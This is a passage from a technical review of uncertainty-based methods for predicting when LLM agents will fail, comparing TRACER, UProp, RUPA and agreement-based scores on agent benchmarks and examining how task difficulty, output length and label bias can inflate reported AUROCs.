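(1 − w) × (mean of the K highest r_t) + w × (highest r_t)

In the example of the confident loop, with K = 4 and w = 0.5, token scores alone give the run a score of 0.30. If the looping steps also have a repetition score of 0.95 and α is 1, the run's score rises to 0.95, higher than that of the run in which every step scored 0.4.

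U_t ignores order numbers, though they are often the most important part of a customer service action. D_rep also ignores numbers, so "go to cabinet 4" and "go to cabinet 5" share all their remaining words, and a sensible search would look like a loop. Tayebati and colleagues expect D_rep not to penalize an agent that works through a list, because the names on the list change, but this doesn't help when only the numbers change. A call and its reply can also differ in meaning when nothing is wrong, since a request for an order's details and the details themselves are quite different texts.

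Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on τ²-Bench with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. One of the baselines, SAUP, weights each step's uncertainty according to the agent's situation. These are the AUROCs for predicting failed tasks, averaged over the three models:

| Score | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
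| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| SAUP | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| TRACER | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

TRACER had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and domain, ranging from 0.673 to 0.809. Taking the highest of the four risks at each step also worked better than adding or multiplying them in all nine, with an AUROC 0.004 to 0.050 above the best alternative. TRACER's average AUROC was 0.73, but only 0.65 when it used the agent's signals without the user's.

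These results call for caution because the airline domain has only 50 tasks. Even if half of them failed, the standard error of one AUROC would be about 0.07. In eight of the nine combinations, semantic entropy's AUROC is also exactly 0.002 or 0.003 above the better of normalized entropy and stated confidence. Such a consistent gap is hard to explain for measures that work so differently, and it makes the baseline figures less trustworthy.

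Tayebati and colleagues also prove that TRACER's score puts an upper limit on the probability of failure, but the proof assumes that a step's risk score never understates the step's real risk. That assumption is the main thing in question for any such score.

### UProp: doubt inherited from earlier steps

UProp starts from the idea that an agent can be certain of its current action only because of an uncertain choice it made earlier. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two files to open, and its next command is certain once it has opened either one. The second step has no uncertainty of its own. Seen from the start of the task, though, the second command has an entropy of 0.69, all of it inherited from the first choice. In symbols, leaving out the task description,

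H(a_t) = H(a_t | earlier actions) + I(a_t; earlier actions)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the earlier actions reduces uncertainty about this one.

UProp adds up both parts over all steps and then adjusts for the length of the run. In the example, the two steps contribute 0.69 each, for a sum of 1.39. The entropy of the run is 0.69, because the chain rule counts the choice of file once. The sum counts early uncertainty again at every later step that depends on it, although Duan and colleagues present it as an estimate of the run's entropy. Repeated counting could still be useful, since early uncertainty with lasting consequences may deserve extra weight.

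Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every branch the run could have taken. UProp instead samples ten possible actions at each step and follows one of them. It then estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the wording of the chosen action differs from that of the alternatives. This estimate measures how varied the earlier options were, and it assumes that similar actions lead to similar next steps.

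The main test used five models on tasks on a Linux computer. UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best baseline, predictive entropy averaged over the steps, and 0.715 for perplexity. UProp had the highest AUROC for four of the five models. For Qwen2.5-72B, predictive entropy scored slightly higher, at 0.707 against 0.704.

### RUPA: a graph of dependencies

An early mistake may affect a step much later and leave the steps in between untouched. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, therefore connect each step to the earlier events it seems to depend on. Their method, RUPA, works in four stages:

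1. Give each event in the run a starting uncertainty. For the agent's own output this is entropy. For the environment's replies it depends on signs of trouble, such as errors or empty results.
2. Link the current step to recent events. Simple rules and text similarity identify links such as repetition, a response to an error or the continuation of an earlier idea.
3. Average the uncertainty of the linked events. Repetition links have a strength of 0.95 and plain succession has 0.35, and the weight of a link falls by 20% for each further step back in time. RUPA also adds a penalty if the current step has drifted from the goal.
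4. Combine this average with a fading memory of all earlier steps, and add the result to the current step's own uncertainty.

Stage 3 can miss loops in which the agent repeats a step confidently. A repetition link increases the repeated step's influence on the average, but if that step had low uncertainty, the average stays low. RUPA's final score for the run also uses features of the agent's behaviour, which may make up for this.

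Ma and colleagues compared six methods on τ²-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Model | Entropy | Sequence probability | SAUP | TRACER | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.566 | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
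| Gemma-4-26B | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.823 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.464 | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.670 | 0.694 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

RUPA has the highest average for every model, by 0.010 to 0.048 over the next best method. The choice of model makes a much larger difference. Plain entropy on Gemma-4-31B predicts failure better than RUPA does on any model outside the Gemma family. On τ²-Bench, however, UProp scored higher than RUPA for Gemma-4-31B (0.887 against 0.877) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.716 against 0.577).

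The table also includes a test of TRACER by a different group. TRACER beat normalized entropy on τ²-Bench by an average of 0.16 in its own paper, but by only 0.02 in Ma and colleagues' test on the same benchmark. The models differ, and Ma and colleagues may not have tuned TRACER's five settings as carefully, but a developer who adopts such a method should probably expect a gain closer to 0.02.

An earlier test in the same paper is harder to interpret. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.205 for Qwen3.5-27B on the airline tasks and 0.301 on the retail tasks. Ma and colleagues describe these values as close to random, but 0.205 is far below 0.5, the value for random ranking. The score ranked the airline runs backwards, and reversing it would give 0.795. In the main comparison, the same score for the same model on τ²-Bench has an AUROC of 0.547, so the direction of the ranking may depend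 on how the score combines the steps.

Ma and colleagues grouped MiniMax-M2.7's GAIA runs by entropy and examined the lowest-entropy group, in which the model seemed sure. Scores based on token probabilities were about 0.5 in this group, as expected when all the runs have nearly the same entropy. RUPA reached about 0.85, so it did separate successes from failures among these runs. This result comes from a single group, with one model and one benchmark, and is well above RUPA's 0.736 on all of that model's GAIA runs.

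Replacing RUPA's links with random ones lowered MiniMax-M2.7's average from 0.718 to 0.681. Removing the graph lowered it to 0.678, so the gain came from linking the right steps.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Another approach runs the agent several times on the same task instead of using token probabilities. Mehta's *When Agents Disagree with Themselves* (2026) counts the different action sequences the runs produce. More sequences mean higher uncertainty.

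The count treats two runs as different even if one of them only has a single extra step. *GraphACM* avoids this by comparing actions taken in the same situation, whenever it arises. It merges identical states from ten runs into one graph. In the household simulator, a state includes the agent's location, what it is holding and which objects it has already moved. For each state v, the agreement S_v is the share of pairs of runs that took the same action there, or zero if only one run reached it. The score for the task is

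S = Σ_v n_v S_v / (total number of actions in all runs)

where n_v is the number of runs that reached the state. In the saltshaker task, agreement was 0.44 at the start, where the runs split evenly, and 1 at every state they shared after reaching the right countertop.

The formula also lowers the score when runs loop. Suppose all ten runs cycle through the same six states until the 50-step limit, always choosing the same actions. Each run counts only once per state in the numerator, but all its steps count in the denominator, so the score is 60/500, or 0.12, despite perfect agreement. Failed household runs averaged 46 to 48 steps and successful ones 15 to 23, so the score may partly be detecting wandering there.

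These are the AUROCs for predicting whether at least half of a task's ten runs succeed, averaged over three models:

| Score | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different sequences (Mehta) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.632 |
| Stated confidence | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.769 |
| *GraphACM* | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.811 |

Counting sequences is no better than guessing on AppWorld, probably because almost every run is different. *GraphACM*'s lead over stated confidence is largest on the household tasks and small elsewhere. On WebShop, an online shopping simulator, the agent nearly always searches, clicks on a product, chooses its options and buys it. It can follow this pattern ten times and buy the wrong product each time. Some tasks with no successful run had high agreement, so agreement does not detect consistent mistakes, just as token probabilities do not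 detect confident ones.

Agreement can identify an unreliable task, but not which of the ten runs failed, because all ten share one score.

### Cost and timing

The methods differ as much in cost, and in how early they can warn, as they do in AUROC:

| Method | Extra generation | Needs token probabilities | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER | None | For one of its four signals | During the run |
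| RUPA | None | Yes | During the run |
| UProp | Ten runs, with ten sampled actions per step | Yes | After the sampled runs |
| *GraphACM* | Nine more runs | No | After all ten runs |

For an eight-step task, UProp's default settings require about 800 generated actions instead of eight. In *GraphACM*, running each of 502 tasks ten times with GPT-5.4-mini cost about $245, or roughly 50 cents per task. Repeated runs also need an environment that can be reset to its starting point, so they can't be used when an agent is booking a real flight.

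TRACER and RUPA need only the run in progress and some text comparison. Ma and colleagues cut runs short at various points and found that RUPA predicted failure better than the other methods given the same partial history. They also had agents sample several actions at each step and take the one with the lowest score. With Qwen3.5-27B on Terminal-Bench 2, the success rate was 10.5% with random choice, 14.1% with entropy and 21.3% with RUPA. With MiniMax-M2.7, the success rate with RUPA was only about one point higher than with TRACER (27.0% against 25.9%).

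With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the retail tasks, TRACER raised an alarm within the first fifth of the run in 97% of failed tasks, compared with 66% for semantic entropy. These figures cover only failed runs, so an alarm that always went off would score 100%. A score with an AUROC of 0.673, which is TRACER's figure for complete runs in this setting, can't catch 97% of failures without also flagging at least 31% of successes. The true share could be much higher, and a developer would need to know it before letting the alarm stop an agent.

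## Hard tasks and long outputs as hidden causes of a high AUROC

Most AUROCs for whole runs pool many tasks. A score can then have a high AUROC because it tracks how hard the tasks are, even if it can't separate good attempts at a task from bad ones. Output length can also raise an AUROC, and if the labelling method favours short answers, the increase is a measurement error.

### Two coding tasks, ten attempts each

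Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from Django, an open-source web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, failing once on one and nine times on the other. A predictor could ignore what happens in the runs and give each run its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

The 20 runs form 100 pairs of a failure and a success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the score ranks them correctly. In one pair, the tasks are reversed and the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 18, both runs come from the same task, so they tie and count half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. The within-task AUROC is 0.50, because all attempts at a task have the same score.

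Same-task pairs are 18% of the total here, but almost vanish in a large collection. The researchers counted them in several public collections of repeated runs:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Pairs with the same task and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 0.0088% |
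| Latent Programming Horizons (coding), Laguna-XS.2 runs | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.068% |

More than 99.93% of the pairs therefore compare different tasks or different models. On the SWE-agent runs, a predictor that used only the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but a within-task AUROC of 0.50.

That predictor needs a record of earlier attempts, which a new task doesn't have. A predictor given only the problem description and the name of the code repository had a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. But on LiveClawBench, a predictor given only the difficulty level and domain that the benchmark's developers had assigned to each task reached 0.826. A predictor trained on the runs themselves scored 0.134 lower.

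The same problem affects τ²-Bench, the customer service benchmark. Across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent setup, predicting a run's failure from the results of other attempts at the same task gave a median AUROC of 0.855. TRACER's average AUROCs were lower, at 0.69 on the retail tasks and 0.76 on the telecom tasks, though it was tested on different models. TRACER may well respond to what happens in a run, but AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.76 don't prove that it does.

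Pooling attempts from different agents can also make a predictor look better than it is. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) scored attempts by combining each agent's ability with the task's predicted difficulty. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715, because the better agents succeeded more often.

If an agent attempts each task only once, there are never two attempts at the same task to compare. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a pooled AUROC from such an experiment can't show by itself that a score contains information about the attempt. Oh and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence but ran each customer service task only once per model, so their AUROCs have this limitation.

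### How much monitors detect within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor on features such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools used. These are its results on the SWE-agent runs:

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

In a fixed set of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The fixed set matters because runs that end early drop out of the later rows, which could change the results. On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 throughout the first 20 turns, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67.

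Existing monitors did no better early on. The researchers rebuilt Automata, which turns a run into a sequence of activity types, and closely matched its published pooled AUROC on complete runs (0.806 against 0.799). But after one turn, its within-task AUROC was only 0.507. EarlyEval reached 0.49 to 0.52 after one step, and probes on the hidden states of two models averaged 0.509 and 0.513.

Failures were easier to predict for weaker models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the rank correlation between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, but results from small models may not carry over to better ones.

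None of these monitors used perplexity, sequence probability or token entropy, so the study doesn't show how well those scores work within a task. In a related experiment, Bulut tried to predict whether two small models would solve maths problems, using the first 512 tokens of reasoning that could run to 16,384. The predictors were token entropy, negative log-probabilities and features of the hidden states. A baseline that used only the problem and the model had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding the early signals raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a useful signal is still possible.

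Bulut also tested a hidden-state probe on 128 problems with 256 attempts each. After four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496.

A within-task AUROC excludes tasks on which a model always succeeds or always fails. In the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, these made up 59% to 78% of model–task combinations, depending on the collection.

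### Choosing tasks and stopping runs

Knowing which tasks are hard helps in deciding which ones to attempt, how much to spend on each and which model to start with. Deciding whether to stop a run, or which of several attempts to trust, requires information about the run itself. Deferring to a larger model can use both kinds of information. An agent that applies one perplexity threshold to all its tasks will call the larger model more often on tasks where it is uncertain throughout. This can be sensible even if perplexity doesn't identify the step that goes wrong.

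Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these uses by replaying recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens, working through the tasks in rotation solved 53 of 500, while a policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token solved 162. The policy started with another model's success rates and updated them as it went. It also used each task's average token count from the full set of recorded runs, which wouldn't be available for new tasks.

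They then added Automata to this policy to stop runs that, after five turns, looked likely to fail. In a test on 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2, the number of solved tasks fell by 0.6 to 4.2 on average, depending on the budget, and every 95% interval included zero. When runs were stopped without choosing between tasks, the agent solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than with the policy alone.

In simulations with monitors of known accuracy, early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Most of the real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The required AUROC depends on the tasks as well as the budget. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did with 25 million.

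### The step number as a rival predictor

When researchers label every step with the outcome of its run, the step number alone can predict failure. Failed runs often continue to the step limit, so most late steps belong to failed runs. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, on TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and on the shopping tasks of WebShop. These are the pooled AUROCs:

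| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Sequence probability | 0.706 | 0.593 | 0.762 |
| Stated confidence | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Step number and output length | 0.769 | 0.849 | 0.858 |
| Mean token entropy, adjusted for both | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.810 |

The step number and output length together predicted failure better than either token score in all three environments. But on ALFWorld and WebShop, though not on TextWorld, entropy kept most of its predictive power after Hathidara removed the part that those two variables could explain. The remaining predictive power could still come from task difficulty, because each game had only one recorded run. The WebShop figures also rest on about 20 successful steps. Stated confidence looks especially weak partly because the model often left out the number, which then counted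 as 50%. When the model gave a number, the AUROC was 0.61 on ALFWorld and 0.62 on TextWorld.

Training also changed how well entropy predicted failure. Hathidara trained the model to state confidence that matched the outcomes of its runs, and its average token entropy fell to about a sixth of its earlier value. The AUROC of entropy dropped to 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, so failing runs tended to have lower entropy than successful ones. A developer who fine-tunes a model would therefore have to validate its token scores again.

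In a separate experiment with several attempts at each ALFWorld task, the step number had a pooled AUROC of 0.817, higher than the 0.740 for stated confidence. Over the first three steps, the AUROC was 0.499 for the step number and 0.689 for stated confidence. Hathidara also compared stated confidence only between attempts at the same task that had reached the same step, which removes the effects of task difficulty and position. Stated confidence then had an AUROC of 0.633.

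Checkpoints such as "a quarter of the way through" can also inflate an AUROC, because they depend on the run's final length. Automata had an AUROC of 0.630 at that point, and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Li, Yu and colleagues used such checkpoints for their search agents, so even their weak halfway results might be slightly better than a real monitor could achieve.

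### When the label also depends on length

Santilli and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random labelling mistakes don't favour any uncertainty measure, but mistakes that depend on output length will bias the AUROC if the uncertainty score also depends on length.

Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 30 of each are right. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so a score that only counts tokens has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the checking program wrongly rejects half of the long right answers, it labels 20 short and 35 long answers as errors, and 30 short and 15 long ones as successes. The token count then gets an AUROC of 0.65, while a score that falls with length gets 0.35.

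Such mistakes are easy to make with ROUGE-L, a common measure of the overlap between an answer and a reference. Its usual form, F1, combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because five of its six words don't match. Several papers on uncertainty count answers that score below 0.5 as wrong, which would include this one.

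Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven ways of checking answers, using four models and four question sets. The ranking of the measures depended on the checking method. Counting tokens or characters was competitive with real uncertainty measures when the check relied on overlapping words or similar text representations, but the two counts ranked last when another language model judged the answers.

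Santilli and colleagues had people label 450 answers, four people per answer, to find out which checks to trust. Language models' judgements agreed best with the human labels. This supports using a model as a judge, but the judge can share other biases with a score. For example, they suggest that a judge and a model's stated confidence might both respond to writing style.

### Removing the effect of length

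Dividing an uncertainty score by output length doesn't necessarily make it independent of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that the negative log-probability of the whole sequence rose with the length of translations, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell. The quality of the translations hardly depended on their length, so both trends were misleading.

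Their correction fits a straight line to the uncertainty scores u of a set of outputs, with the number of tokens L as the predictor:

û = αL + β

The corrected score is u − û, the amount by which an output is more uncertain than usual for its length. This version of the correction requires no labels. Suppose the line for an agent's sequence probability is 0.05L + 0.2. An action with 10 tokens and a score of 0.9 is 0.2 above the line, and one with 40 tokens and a score of 1.8 is 0.4 below it. The longer action therefore has the higher score before the correction but the lower one afterwards.

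The correction goes too far if long outputs really are worse. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy fell as answers got longer, probably because harder problems need more steps. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line, q̂ = δL + γ, which predicts quality from length using labelled examples. The corrected score becomes

u − û − q̂

Subtracting the predicted quality makes an output look more uncertain if outputs of its length tend to be bad. The subtraction makes sense only if uncertainty and quality are on comparable scales.

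The table shows the average change in PRR after the correction. For translation, the figures use the quality measure COMET:

| Measure | Translation | Summaries | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

The maths results make sense if sequence probability already rose with length by about the right amount, while perplexity and entropy did not. The function-call results were similar, in that the sum beat the average mainly on mixtures in which longer outputs failed more often. But Vashurin and colleagues didn't test agents, and a straight line may fit poorly when an agent writes both short commands and long messages.

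### When length is a fair signal

Length is legitimate evidence if longer outputs really fail more often, outputs aren't wrongly labeled as failures because they are long, and the length is known when the agent has to decide. The length of a function call can meet these conditions, because the agent can score the call before making it. The total length of a run fails the last condition, because it is unknown until the run ends. In the household simulator, a run that reaches its fiftieth step without success has failed by definition, so predicting failure from that length is trivial.

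Even when longer answers really do contain more errors, the effect of length can hide whether token probabilities add any information beyond it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports a test of uncertainty measures on answers that people had checked against source documents. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty measures.

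The study then compared only answers of similar length by computing AUROCs within each fifth. Token count had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. Sequence probability still reached 0.64 to 0.75 for Mistral-7B but was near or below 0.5 for both Llama models, so it contained information beyond length only for Mistral-7B.

### An accurate warning that made agents worse

A predictor can also be accurate without helping the agent. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the critic, to predict from each step whether a run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on 21 tasks that were not in its training data. When the predicted risk of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

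They tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts), GAIA (tasks for general assistants) and ALFWorld. The table shows success rates without the critic and with the best of four versions of the intervention:

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
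| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

GAIA had only 30 tasks, so the smaller changes on it could be due to chance, but MiniMax-M2.1's losses are far too large to be explained that way. The only clear gain was Qwen-3-8B's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, where it nearly always failed without help.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this pattern with three quantities. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

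change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B had r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%, so intervention could help only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% did, which gives a predicted gain of 4.5 points. With the same r and d but a failure rate of 50%, the agent would lose 22 points.

Estimates of r and d also include ordinary variation between attempts. On HotPotQA, taking the better of two runs would have raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 57% to 68%. If both were ordinary runs, about a quarter of its failures would have become successes on a second attempt without any intervention. This variation doesn't affect the overall change in the success rate, but it means that not all of r and d can be attributed to the critic.

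Most of the harm seems to have come from interrupting the agent itself. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 49% of the time when the system undid its actions at random, about as often as the critic would have. With the critic, it succeeded 51% of the time, or 54% with a stricter threshold. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. Even a perfect critic, which intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised the success rate by just 4 to 8 points across the three agents.

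Task difficulty may also have contributed to the paradox. Vasudev and colleagues calculated the critic's AUROC across all the test tasks together and don't report a within-task figure. A critic that mainly recognized hard tasks could have a high AUROC and still interrupt attempts that would have succeeded.

### Checks that make a comparison trustworthy

Differences between uncertainty measures are often small enough for any of these problems to reverse them. A comparison is much easier to trust if the researchers take these steps:

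- Run each task several times and report the within-task AUROC next to the pooled one, with the number of tasks that had both outcomes. If only one attempt is possible, show what the score adds to a predictor that knows only the task.
- Include simple rivals, such as the number of tokens, the step number and a check for repeated actions. Compare outputs of similar length and steps at the same position.
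- Evaluate forecasts after a fixed number of steps or tokens, not at a fraction of the final length.
- Check a sample of the labels against human judgement, and test whether the mistakes depend on length or on anything else that affects the scores.
- Choose how to combine step scores before looking at the test results. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), changing this rule moved the AUROC of one token-probability score on τ²-Bench from 0.725 to 0.228.
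- Resample whole tasks and give an interval for the difference between two measures. The same study's 95% intervals typically extended 0.10 either side of the AUROC, even where both outcomes were reasonably common, so it treats its rankings as descriptive only.
- Test the intervention as well as the prediction, against the same number of random interventions and against spending the same tokens on extra attempts or better-chosen tasks. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on 50 to 100 tasks before an agent goes into use.
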